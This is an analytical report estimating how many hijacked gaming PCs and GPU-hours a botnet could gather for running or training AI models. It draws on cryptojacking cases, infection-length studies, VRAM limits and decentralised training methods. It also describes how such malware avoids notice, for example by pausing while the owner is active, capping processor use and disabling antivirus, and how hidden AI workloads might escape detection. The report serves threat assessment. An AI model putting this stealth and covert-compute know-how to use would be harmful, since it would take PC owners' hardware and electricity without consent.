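The whole campaign used seven wallets and earned about 163,000 XMR, a hundred times as much as these two wallets combined. If the other wallets earned at similar rates, more than a million addresses must have connected to them over three years. The number of PCs infected on any one day was probably a small fraction of that total, which counts every address that ever connected.

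In January 2018, the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 Windows machines in the Smominru botnet, the largest count for any Monero botnet from this period. Most were probably servers. Smominru was earning about 24 XMR a day, or 0.6% of the roughly 3,800 XMR issued daily by the whole network. That was roughly the output of 10,000 to 20,000 ordinary PCs working full time, or 2–4% of the number infected. Servers rarely have gaming cards, so even this count is little evidence of how many GPUs botnets have reached.

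Infecting a machine is also easier than keeping it useful. Whenever Monero's developers changed the puzzle, every copy of the mining software needed an update. About 72% of the campaigns in the 2019 study stopped around the April 2018 change, and only 3.5% were still active after the March 2019 change. Many operators may have lost interest, but others probably couldn't update the machines they had infected. The malware could still have been on those PCs, and a company counting infections would have included them.

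### How many machines Crackonosh had at work

Crackonosh is the most useful case for gaming PCs because it spread through pirated games, including *Grand Theft Auto V*, *Far Cry 5* and *NBA 2K19*. In its June 2021 analysis, *Crackonosh*, the antivirus company Avast reported that the malware had been circulating since at least June 2018 and that Avast had found it on more than 222,000 devices since December 2020. The malware's main purpose was to install XMRig and mine Monero. Avast found payment statistics for only one of the wallets, which had received about 9,000 XMR, then worth over $2 million.

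Avast does not mention any GPU mining by Crackonosh. XMRig can use graphics cards, but most of them would have added little to its mining after November 2019. Crackonosh is therefore evidence that malware can reach PCs used for gaming, but it is not a confirmed case of GPU mining.

Its earnings can still show how many PCs were working. A miner's share of new coins is on average the same as its share of the network's speed, so:

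coins earned ÷ coins issued in the period = share of the network

share of the network × network speed ÷ speed of one PC = full-time machine equivalent

The number of coins issued is the most certain input because a fixed formula determines it. Monero issued about 1.8 million coins between June 2018 and June 2021, and the wallet received 0.5% of them. The same formula gives a total supply of 16.9 million coins in April 2019, close to the 17.0 million that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's figures imply.

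Network speed and PC speed are less certain, and both changed with the puzzle. Rough values for three dates give:

| Period | Network speed, hashes per second | An ordinary PC | Network in ordinary PCs | 0.5% of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 450 million | 250 | 1.8 million | 9,000 |
| 2020 | 1.3 billion | 2,000 | 650,000 | 3,250 |
| Mid-2021 | 2.5 billion | 2,000 | 1.25 million | 6,250 |

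About 5,000 machines is a reasonable central estimate, compared with 222,000 infections. It assumes that each machine computes 2,000 hashes per second. Recent gaming PCs with eight-core processors could compute three or four times as many, so fewer of them would be needed to reach the same total. Old laptops are slower, so it would take more of them.

The least certain input is when the wallet earned its coins. Avast's infection count covers about seven months, but the malware had existed for three years. If the wallet had earned all 9,000 coins in those seven months, its share would have been about 5.5% of the 165,000 coins issued, and it would have needed some 60,000 PCs. It probably earned them over a longer period, since Avast found 30 versions of the malware's main program dating from January 2018 to November 2020. Still, the number of PCs mining near the end could have been several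 times the three-year average.

Counting wallets that Avast could not trace would also raise the estimate, but they can't account for most of the gap. If 222,000 PCs had mined full time for three years, Crackonosh would have earned about 400,000 XMR, or 22% of all the Monero issued in that time. That is more than half the amount Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to 2,235 campaigns over nearly five years.

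A better explanation is that the 222,000 devices were not all infected at once. They amount to about 1,100 new ones a day. SecurityBrief UK's *Avast finds cybercriminals are targeting gamers with cryptomining malware* (2021) gives a similar rate of over 800 a day for June 2021. If infections arrive at a steady rate, the number infected at once is the daily arrivals multiplied by how long the average infection lasts:

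1,100 a day × 7 days = 7,700 machines

1,100 a day × 40 days = 44,000 machines

Nobody knows how long Crackonosh lasted on a typical PC. It disabled Windows' built-in security software and deleted several antivirus products, which would have helped it survive. But Avast counted devices on which it had detected the malware, and some of those detections may have ended the infection before it earned anything.

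The infected machines did not work full time either. A gaming PC is off for much of the day, and mining malware often limits itself to 30–40% of the processor to avoid notice, according to NSFOCUS's *Botnet Trend Report-12*. A PC that mines for a third of the day at 35% counts as 0.12 of a full-time machine. On those assumptions, producing the output of 5,000 full-time machines would take about 43,000 infected PCs, which matches an average infection of 40 days. The assumptions are guesses, though ordinary ones, and they explain the gap without any large hidden wallets.

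Avast also tried to count the infected machines directly by scanning the internet for PCs that responded to the system Crackonosh used to pass updates between them. It found about 370. Home routers usually block unexpected messages from outside, so most infected PCs could not have answered, and the scan doesn't provide even a rough estimate of how many there were.

Crackonosh earned 0.04 XMR per infected device, compared with 0.07 and 0.16 per address for the two Freebuf wallets and about 0.02 per machine for Smominru. Coins were easier to earn in the earlier years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that mining botnets normally produce little for the number of machines they infect.

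Even if Crackonosh infected 43,000 gaming PCs at once, each with a discrete graphics card, it would have reached 0.03% of today's 150 million cards. The real share was probably lower, because games such as *The Sims 4* also run on PCs with integrated graphics. But Avast protected only some of the world's PCs, so more could have been infected than its data suggest.

### Gaming PCs as targets since 2023

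In the clearest recent case of GPU mining, criminals seeking powerful graphics cards targeted people installing 3D modelling and graphic design software, who tend to own such cards. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, described the campaign in 2023. It had been active since at least November 2021 and installed two GPU mining programs, PhoenixMiner and lolMiner. Most victims were in French-speaking countries. Talos did not estimate how many machines the criminals infected.

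Criminals who infected gamers' PCs in early 2025 mined with the processor and left the graphics card idle. The Russian security company Kaspersky found their Monero miner in pirated copies of games such as *BeamNG.drive* and *Garry's Mod*. The operators targeted powerful machines, and the miner ran only on PCs with at least eight processor cores. In March 2025, Kaspersky reported a separate campaign that had infected at least 2,000 users in Russia, also with a miner based on XMRig.

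In July 2026, the FBI arrested a 21-year-old student from Florida accused of publishing games on Steam that contained malware. The case is the best measured of 2026, though it involved no mining. The operation infected 8,000 PCs and ran for nearly two years, according to TechSpot's *FBI arrests 21-year-old accused of infecting 8,000 PCs with malware* (2026). In an earlier appeal to victims, the FBI named seven games and dated most of the activity to between May 2024 and January 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Calls for Help to Track Steam Malware Campaign*.

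The malware stole passwords and emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Prosecutors say the group took at least $220,000 from about 80 wallets (Сизов, 2026, *ФБР заарештувало чоловіка, що через ігри Steam спустошував криптовалютні гаманців жертв*). No published account mentions mining, so the case adds to the count of machines ever infected but not to the number of GPUs used for mining.

GPU botnets are rare partly because the accounts on a gaming PC are often worth more to criminals than its graphics card. The thefts come to about $27 per infected PC, even though only one victim in a hundred lost a wallet, while Crackonosh earned about $9 per infected device by mining, at June 2021 prices. Stealing also takes only minutes, whereas mining malware has to stay on the machine for weeks and makes the fans run louder. Criminals do still mine, as a campaign that Microsoft reported in May 2026 shows.

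The number of PCs that the Steam malware reached is more relevant than low mining profits to what an operator seeking AI computing power could do, because that operator would have different motives from a miner. Even with games in the world's largest PC games shop and promotion on Discord, LinkedIn and Telegram, the group behind it infected about 8,000 PCs in nearly two years. That is 0.005% of the installed base, and not all were infected at once.

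### The largest Windows botnets of any kind

No GPU botnet has a reliable machine count, so the best upper bound on their reach comes from the largest Windows botnets ever built for any purpose. Those botnets' operators had strong reasons to infect as many PCs as they could, whether or not the PCs had graphics cards.

Conficker probably infected more PCs at once than any other malware. This worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, appeared in late 2008 and held several million PCs in 2009. Five million would have been about 0.5% of the world's PCs at the time. ZeroAccess held 1–1.9 million PCs, or 0.05–0.1% of the world's total of about 1.9 billion at the time. When the FBI took down Qakbot, a botnet used to spread ransomware, in August 2023, it identified more than 700,000 infected computers, equal to about 0.05% of the roughly 1.4 billion Windows devices in use.

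| Botnet | Share of PCs | The same share of 150 million gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | about 0.5% | 750,000 |
| ZeroAccess, 2012–2013 | 0.05–0.1% | 75,000–150,000 |
| Qakbot, 2023 | 0.05% | 75,000 |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that gaming PCs are as easy to infect as other PCs. They may be easier to infect, because gamers download mods, cheats and pirated games, and some switch off their antivirus software to run them. But gaming PCs are also newer than average, which may make them harder to infect, since many of the office PCs that these botnets infected ran old versions of Windows.

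A reach of 0.05–0.1% is realistic for a very successful botnet today. A repeat of Conficker is less likely because Windows now installs security updates automatically and includes antivirus software. An unknown flaw in Windows or in software that most gamers use could still let malware briefly spread that widely, so 0.5% is a reasonable ceiling for planning. A reach of 0.5% would give an operator more than the 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home gathered at its peak, but 0.1% would not.

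Larger botnet figures in the news usually refer to something other than GPU-mining machines. In 2024, the US Department of Justice tied 911 S5, a botnet that sold criminals access to other people's internet connections, to 19 million IP addresses. The botnet consisted of Windows PCs, but the count covered several years. Other recent large botnets contain few or no PCs. Google said in 2025 that BadBox 2.0 had infected more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. Aisuru, which launched record-breaking floods of internet traffic that year, ran mainly on home routers and cameras. These devices can send a lot of traffic, but they have no graphics card that could run or train a large AI model.

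## How owners limit the hours a hijacked GPU can work

Gamers' strong graphics cards make them attractive victims for anyone who wants GPU time, but gamers are also hard to exploit because they notice when those cards slow down. Many watch their frame rate, the number of images the card draws per second, and some keep a temperature reading on the screen while they play. Someone who uses a PC only for email might not notice the same loss of speed for months.

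An owner can notice a hidden program that works the GPU hard. Games stutter because they have to share the GPU, the fans get louder, the PC gives off more heat, and the electricity bill goes up. Windows also shows how busy the GPU is, so an owner who checks while no game is running can see that something else is using it.

In 2013, a player noticed that last sign, high GPU use on an idle PC, and found a hidden miner, according to PC Gamer's *ESEA release malware into public client, forcing users to farm Bitcoins*. An employee of ESEA, an American e-sports league, had added code to its anti-cheat program that mined Bitcoin on players' graphics cards. In a statement reprinted in GosuGamers' *ESEA caught using client to mine bitcoins*, an ESEA executive admitted that the mining had started on 14 April and lasted just over two weeks. He also said the miner had set off antivirus warnings.

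The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013) reported that the miner was on 14,000 PCs and earned $3,700. Players had installed ESEA's program themselves, which sets the case apart from an ordinary botnet, but it is a rare GPU-mining case with both a machine count and a record of the coins mined.

### What the owner pays for electricity

A mid-range card such as the RTX 5070 draws about 250 watts at full load. Over a 30-day month, that comes to:

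250 watts × 24 hours × 30 days = 180 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

250 watts × 4 hours × 30 days = 30 kWh

US households will pay an average of about 18 cents per kWh for electricity in 2026, according to a government forecast reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026*. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast a summer price of 26.25 cents on the Pacific coast.

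| | Full load all day | Four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity added per month | 180 kWh | 30 kWh |
| Cost at the US average price | $32 | $5.40 |
| Cost at the Pacific price | $47 | $7.90 |

The same EIA forecast put the average Pacific household's summer bill at $173 a month, $9 more than the year before. A card running all day would add 27% to that bill, an increase many people would question. Running it four hours a day would add less than 5%, slightly less than the forecast rise. If the PC would otherwise have been asleep, its other parts might draw another 50 to 100 watts during those hours, but the total increase would still be easy to miss.

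Electricity bills are unlikely to expose a program that runs only a few hours a day. Noise and slow games are more likely to expose it, because the owner notices them immediately and can connect them with the PC.

### The campaign that Microsoft reported in May 2026

On 26 May 2026, Microsoft described a cryptojacking campaign whose operators wanted powerful graphics cards more than a large number of machines. They set up fake download sites for free utilities, including HWMonitor, which shows a PC's temperatures, and FurMark, which tests graphics cards under load. People who download such tools tend to own powerful cards. Most victims apparently reached the sites through search engines, but Microsoft also found signs that AI chatbots had sent some users there.

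Microsoft had identified more than 150 web domains linked to the campaign since March. It published no count of infected PCs, and the count can't be inferred from the number of domains. All three mining programs that the malware could install were mainly for GPUs, so this is a clear case of GPU mining, unlike Crackonosh.

The malware stopped mining when the GPU was busy or the owner was using the PC. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft warns GPU mining malware is being spread to users* says this probably hid the usual warning signs, such as sudden drops in frame rate, overheating and fans that stay loud.

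Pausing while the owner is using the PC loses a lot of computing power, because that is when the PC is most reliably on. Once the owner leaves, it may go to sleep within the hour or be off until the next evening. A miner that pauses for any activity also loses the time the owner spends reading or writing, when the graphics card is almost idle. The infection lasts longer but runs for fewer hours each day, and Microsoft's report doesn't show how much longer it lasts.

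### How many hours are left

The best measurements of idle PCs come from volunteer computing. *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems* (Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson, 2008) recorded when the processors of 112,268 PCs were free to work for SETI@home and similar projects. About 81% of the PCs were in homes. The average PC was available 62% of the time, or nearly 15 hours a day.

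Measurements from 2006 give a similar result. Anderson and Fedak found that the volunteer software was running 81% of the time. While it was running, the PC was connected to a network 83% of the time and the software was allowed to work 84% of the time. If these conditions were independent, all three held 56% of the time.

A hijacked gaming PC would offer far fewer hours, for three reasons:

- Volunteers wanted to help, and many left their PCs on to do so.
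- By default, the software stopped when someone used the mouse or keyboard, but 72% of volunteers had allowed it to continue. Much of the measured time was therefore time when the owner was at the PC.
- The studies measured processors, not graphics cards, on PCs from before 2009. Newer PCs go to sleep more readily when nobody is using them.

Steam gives a rough idea of how long ordinary gaming PCs are on. It normally starts with the computer, so the number of people logged in approximates the number of Steam PCs that are running. In 2021 Steam had 132 million monthly users and a record of about 27 million online at once. If the average over the day and the year was 20 million, then:

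20 million ÷ 132 million = 15% of the time, or 3.6 hours a day

About a third of the people logged in to Steam are usually in a game. That makes 1.2 hours of play a day, or eight hours a week, which is close to what surveys of gamers report. For the other 2.4 hours they are logged in each day, owners are either doing something else on the PC or have left it on unused.

The 3.6-hour figure is probably too low for how long a gaming PC is on, because some owners stop Steam from starting automatically and the monthly total includes people who logged in only once. A desktop gaming PC might reasonably be on for eight hours a day, with the owner using it for four. That leaves four idle hours, or 17% of the day, available to a hijacker. The true average could be as low as two hours or as high as eight, but it is very unlikely to reach the volunteers' 15.

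The ESEA case suggests that even four hours may be generous. Its miner earned about 29.3 bitcoins in some 17 days, when the whole network was issuing about 3,600 a day and running at roughly 65 trillion hashes per second:

29.3 ÷ (17 × 3,600) = 0.048% of the network

0.048% × 65 trillion = 31 billion hashes per second

A modest graphics card of the time computed about 100 million hashes per second, so the miner's output matched that of about 310 such cards running nonstop, or 2% of the 14,000 PCs. With faster cards, the share would be smaller. Some of those PCs may never have mined, so the 2% does not directly measure available hours, but it is another example of many machines producing little output.

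Individual PCs also differ widely from the average. In the study by Kondo and colleagues, PCs that were available at least 90% of the time supplied 40% of the total processor time. A botnet would probably also get much of its output from the few PCs whose owners never switch them off.

Short breaks in an owner's use of a PC add little computing time. In *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues analysed records from about 230,000 SETI@home computers. Among the PCs whose free periods followed no regular pattern, the shortest 80% of those periods made up about 10% of the available time. Most of the available time came in long stretches, such as nights when the owner had left the PC on.

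Kondo and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a PC's speed and its availability. This is some evidence against the concern that the best hardware has the fewest free hours. However, they compared the processor speeds of volunteers' PCs, and people who buy expensive graphics cards to play games may behave differently.

Availability changes with the time of day too. In the time zone that includes France, Germany and Spain, it was about 20% below its maximum between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., perhaps because people switched their PCs off at night. In the eastern US time zone, it dipped slightly during the working day. A botnet concentrated in one region would therefore gain and lose machines at the same times each day.

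A PC's absence matters most when other PCs have to wait for it. Kondo and colleagues simulated a job in which every PC had to wait for all the others every ten minutes. They chose the PCs that had been most available over the previous two months, but with 300 PCs the job still slowed sharply because one was almost completely unavailable during the simulated week.

### Why laptops offer less

Owners usually close a gaming laptop when they aren't using it, which puts it to sleep. It may also be in a bag, away from a power socket and the internet.

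Hidden GPU work is obvious on a laptop running on battery because it drains the battery so quickly. Airline rules keep most laptop batteries below 100 watt-hours, so a GPU drawing 100 watts would empty a full one in less than an hour. Even volunteer projects avoid draining batteries, and Anderson explains that BOINC runs on phones and tablets only when they are plugged in and fully charged. His estimate that mobile devices are available 40% of the time refers to phones and tablets, so it is a poor guide to gaming laptops.

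Even when plugged in, a laptop has less room for cooling than a desktop, so its manufacturer limits the GPU's power, and the chip slows down further (or "throttles") when it gets hot. The owner also sits close to the fans and may hear them. Throttling lowers the GPU's speed during available hours, so it belongs under utilisation in the formula, but it means a laptop does less computing in an hour than a desktop with a similar card.

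Two available hours a day is a reasonable guess for laptops. If a third of infected gaming machines are laptops and the rest are desktops available for four hours, the average is 3.3 hours, or 14% of the day. About seven infected machines would then supply as many GPU hours as one running continuously. A range of 5–30% of the day covers most of the uncertainty in the average.

### How long infections last

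Machines also leave a botnet permanently. Antivirus software removes the malware, owners reinstall Windows or replace their PCs, and authorities sometimes seize the servers that control the botnet.

The most useful measurements for home PCs come from the Netherlands. Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, followed 425 customers of an internet provider who had Windows malware between May 2020 and May 2021. They tracked customers instead of IP addresses, and counted the days between each infection's first and last appearance in a security organisation's daily reports.

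The median infection lasted zero days, meaning at least half appeared on only one day. The mean was 36 days because a minority lasted much longer. About 10% remained after 180 days, and the longest lasted 359 days.

The mean infection length determines a botnet's size. It is also close to the 40-day average that would reconcile Crackonosh's detections with its earnings. The quarter of Dutch infections that lasted 26 days or more accounted for over 80% of all infected time. On any given day, therefore, most of the PCs in a botnet belong to owners who are slow to notice or remove malware.

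None of this malware was specifically for mining. A program that makes the fans loud might not last as long, and one that pauses might last longer. The internet provider also emailed infected customers, which probably shortened the infections. A PC may have been infected for some time before the first report.

Other measurements vary widely. The security company Fortinet reported in 2018 that 58.5% of botnet infections disappeared the same day and only about 5% lasted more than a week. Its data came from company networks, where IT staff look for infections. Another security company, Trend Micro, estimated a median of 300 days, according to The Register's *Malware lingers months on infected PCs* (2009). It tracked 100 million IP addresses and counted repeated infections at the same address as one, which would make infections look longer. Earlier estimates had been about six weeks, much closer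 to the Dutch mean.

With a mean of 36 days, an operator needs a constant supply of new victims. Keeping 75,000 gaming PCs infected, or 0.05% of the world's gaming cards, would take:

75,000 ÷ 36 = about 2,100 new infections a day

That is nearly twice the rate at which Avast found Crackonosh on new devices. The malware that criminals distributed through Steam games infected 8,000 PCs in nearly two years, or about 11 a day. If each infection had lasted as long as the Dutch mean, only about 400 of those PCs would have been infected at once.

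Legitimate projects also lose volunteers. Anderson and Fedak found that a computer stayed with SETI@home for an average of 91 days, not counting those still active. People had chosen to install that program and could see what it was doing, so hidden software on gaming PCs probably wouldn't last much longer on average.

A takedown can make a botnet useless to its operators without removing the malware from infected machines. Security organisations took over the web addresses through which Conficker received instructions in 2009, and its creators later abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the takeover. In the median country, the number fell by only 37% a year. A survey would have counted those machines as infected, although they did no work for the people who had infected them.

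Mining botnets are also vulnerable because they rely on mining pools to pay them. In 2018, bans by pools and a change in the mining puzzle nearly shut down the largest campaign that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied. AI work doesn't need a mining pool, so such bans would not affect it. But it still needs servers to hand out the work and collect the results, and investigators can trace and seize them.

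### Whether AI work would be easier to notice

At full load, AI work uses about as much electricity as mining and makes about as much heat and noise. It differs in how much memory, disk space and network traffic it uses.

An AI model has to stay in the card's memory while it runs. The 4-bit version of the image generator FLUX.dev, for example, leaves just over 2 GB free on a 12 GB card. A new game often needs several times that, so it would stutter or fail to load properly until the model was unloaded. Some mining has the same problem. Ethereum mining, for instance, needed about 5 GB of VRAM by 2022. A model of several gigabytes would also have to reload after each interruption, which wastes part of every short idle period.

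Volunteer computing projects have traditionally used far less memory, disk space and data than AI models do. SETI@home used about 32 MB of ordinary memory and 10 MB of disk space, and it processed around 25 KB of data per hour of processor time. A 10 GB model needs a thousand times as much disk space and takes about 13 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. An owner with a nearly full disk or a monthly data limit might notice it, but many games are ten times that size, and their updates can be as large as the model.

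Once the model is on the PC, answering text requests uses little bandwidth, because the questions and answers are short. But training a model together with other PCs requires uploading updates, which could slow the household's video calls and online games.

AI work may be harder for antivirus software to recognise than mining. Security companies know the common mining programs and the addresses of the main mining pools, while many gamers run AI programs on purpose. Antivirus software can still detect the software that installs and controls a hidden program, whatever job the graphics card is doing.

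A small model that answers text requests would be about as noticeable as a cryptocurrency miner. A model that fills the graphics card's memory would be more noticeable whenever the owner starts a game. Training a model jointly with other PCs would also slow the internet connection, giving the owner another sign of the hijacking.

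## What fits in the memory of a gaming card

A graphics card that worked well for mining may be nearly useless for a large AI model, because mining needs far less memory. A Bitcoin miner can test a guess with the 80 bytes that summarise a block of transactions. Ethereum's designers chose a puzzle that needs more memory, but it still fitted on a 6 GB card. Running an AI model requires quick access to all of its parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them.

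### Running a model

The memory needed to run a model is:

number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, and one stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 16 GB at 16 bits but 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an 8 GB card. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors.

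Most of the working memory holds the key-value cache, a record of the text so far that the model consults for each new token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for every token, at 2 bytes each:

32 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 131 kilobytes per token

A conversation of 2,000 tokens adds about 0.3 GB. A document of 32,000 tokens adds 4.2 GB, more than the model itself takes up at 4 bits.

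Windows and the owner's open programs also use some VRAM. If these and the working memory take 2 GB in total, the rest is available for parameters. The table combines this 2 GB allowance with the memory figures from the November Steam survey.

| Card memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4 bits | Steam systems with at least this much | The same share of 150 million cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
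| 8 GB | 3 billion | 12 billion | 75% | 113 million |
| 12 GB | 5 billion | 20 billion | 40% | 60 million |
| 16 GB | 7 billion | 28 billion | 19% | 29 million |
| 24 GB | 11 billion | 44 billion | 2.3% | 3.5 million |

The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the survey also counts PCs without a graphics card and the sums omit less common sizes such as 10 GB and 32 GB. The 16 GB row is the least certain because of the survey's memory error.

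Most gaming cards can therefore run a small model, but none can hold the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of these now come from Chinese companies. Two well-known examples are DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

| Open-weight model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 12 GB cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
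| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 34 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 50 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion out of a trillion. This reduces the arithmetic by 97% but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

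### Why memory speed limits text generation

Because a card serving one request at a time rereads the parameters for every token, its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read per second) sets an upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters used

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Limit for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 360 GB per second | 90 tokens per second |
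| RTX 5070 | 672 GB per second | 168 tokens per second |
| H100 | 3,350 GB per second | 838 tokens per second |

Five RTX 5070s match one H100 in memory bandwidth, whereas it takes 16 to match its FLOP/s. This advantage applies only while the model is generating text. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), the Microsoft study *Splitwise* distinguished between processing the user's text, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and generating the answer, which depends mainly on memory.

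The H100 regains part of its lead when it serves many users at once, because reading the parameters once can produce a token for each of them. Each conversation needs its own key-value cache, so memory limits how many can run together. With Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, an RTX 5070 has about 6 GB left for caches, enough for 22 conversations of 2,000 tokens. An H100 has 74 GB left, enough for about 282. Including the time to read the caches, the RTX 5070 can produce at most roughly 1,500 tokens per second and the H100 roughly 12,000, so matching one H100 takes eight of the gaming cards.

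### What smaller numbers and system memory cost

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually has little effect on a model's answers, and going to 4 bits usually makes them slightly worse. Below 4 bits, quality tends to fall quickly. Quantisation also speeds up text generation because the card has less data to read from memory, so 4 bits is a sensible assumption for a botnet that runs models.

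Offloading avoids the loss of quality but costs far more speed. It keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which a typical gaming PC can read at perhaps 80 GB per second. An RTX 5070 running Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits could hold 10 GB of the model, leaving 25 GB in ordinary memory. If the main processor handles that part, the time per token is:

10 ÷ 672 + 25 ÷ 80 = 0.33 seconds

That gives three tokens per second, compared with 19 if the card could hold the whole model. Many PCs also lack the system memory to do this. The most common amount in November was 16 GB, found in 41% of surveyed systems, according to HardverFokusz.hu. A PC with 32 GB would have only 7 GB left for Windows and everything the owner was doing.

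Mixture-of-experts models suit offloading better because each token needs only a small part of the model. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a plan to run models of 24–28 billion parameters on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The parts that every token uses would stay in memory, and the laptop would read the rest from its solid-state drive when needed. The 2.7-billion-parameter model is a trial of this method, and the larger models remain a goal.

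### Training needs far more memory

With a standard optimiser, the method that adjusts the parameters during training, each parameter takes about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that small changes don't disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser keeps

An 8 GB card can hold at most 500 million parameters in training, a 12 GB card 750 million and a 24 GB card 1.5 billion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB, more than an H100 has.

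These limits leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that training needs for its backward pass. A card can save memory by discarding most of them and recalculating them later, but this adds about a third to the arithmetic.

Careful engineering can reduce the memory needed for training below what the 16-byte rule implies. *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, by the hobbyist Bl4ckd09, describes training a model with 910 million parameters entirely on one 12 GB RTX 4070. At 16 bytes each, the parameters alone would have needed 14.6 GB, so the run must have used less memory per parameter. It took about 465 hours of GPU time. A hijacked PC available for 3.3 hours a day would need 141 days, about four times the mean length of an infection in the Dutch study.

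The gaming cards with the most memory can train somewhat larger models. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports training 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on RTX 5090s, using 8-bit numbers for part of the work. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model would fill the card's 32 GB before any activations were stored. The best of these models cost less than $6,900 in computing and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024. These cards can thus train useful small models, but very few gaming PCs have one.

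Offloading also helps with training. Moving the precise copy and the running averages to ordinary memory leaves 4 bytes per parameter on the card, so an 8 GB card could hold 2 billion parameters, not counting activations. The PC would then need 24 GB of ordinary memory for the offloaded data, and the card would have to wait while data moved back and forth.

Adapting an existing model takes much less memory than training a new one. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added alongside them. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while the pair of matrices typically added to it has 131,000, less than 1% as many. An 8-billion-parameter model frozen at 4 bits takes 4 GB, and training another 80 million parameters at 16 bytes each takes 1.3 GB. Together they fit on an 8 GB card if the training texts are short. The method works well for teaching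 a model a style or a narrow task, but it works poorly for adding a lot of new knowledge and cannot replace training a model from scratch.

### Splitting one model over many cards

A model too large for one card can be split among several. The usual method for slow connections is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. The main advantage of splitting, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, is that small cards can take part without limiting the size of the whole model.

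Petals, first described in 2022, showed that volunteers could run a model together over the internet, with each loading part of it and serving that part to the others. According to BigScience's *Petals*, the system generates up to 6 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to 4 with the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. With the older 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, it generated about one.

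One token per second is still faster than offloading a model as large as BLOOM on a single PC, according to *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025). BLOOM takes up 176 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so a card that had to fetch all of it from ordinary memory at 32 GB per second would need 5.5 seconds per token.

Petals is slow mainly because of network delay. A single token's data is a few kilobytes, but it must pass through every machine in turn before work on the next token can start. If ten machines each add 50 milliseconds, the limit is two tokens per second, however fast their cards are.

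A chain also breaks when one machine leaves. If a hijacked PC stays available for two hours at a time on average, a chain of 50 PCs, enough to hold Kimi K2, would lose one about every two and a half minutes. Spare machines with copies of the same layers could take over, but they would multiply the number of cards needed and have to rebuild the lost key-value caches.

### Training a model in pieces

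Training is harder to split because results have to travel forwards through the layers and corrections have to travel back. SWARM, an early method for doing this, links machines in temporary chains that regroup when one fails. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) used it to train a model with 1 billion parameters over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. The model reused its parameters in several layers and would otherwise have had about 13 billion. They trained it on rented T4s, which are data-centre cards.

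*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged the SWARM results promising but noted how small the model was. A larger one needs wider layers, which produce more data at each boundary between machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the figures for a model whose layers pass on 5,120 numbers per token. One text of 4,096 tokens produces:

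4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits = 671 megabits

Sending the uncompressed data, about 85 megabytes, would take 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second, but the typical machine in the project needed only 0.28 seconds for its calculations. Without compression, its graphics card would have been idle most of the time.

*ResBM* (2026) estimates that the data sent between machines would have to shrink about 300-fold for a 1-gigabit-per-second home connection to match a data-centre link. The gap narrows for larger models because each machine's calculations grow faster than the data it has to send.

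Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, found a way to compress the data sent between machines 100-fold. Each layer of a standard language model adds something to a long list of numbers for every token. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) restricted those additions to combinations of 40 fixed patterns. A machine then sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, and the next machine can rebuild the full list exactly. Ordinary compression at the same rate failed because small errors grew from layer to layer.

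In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated 80-megabit-per-second connections, the method processed 592 tokens per second. The speed was 603 tokens per second with a data-centre connection and 36 on the slow connection without compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cloud GPUs in four regions as fast as on 64 in one region. Both tests used data-centre cards with 24 GB of memory rather than home machines.

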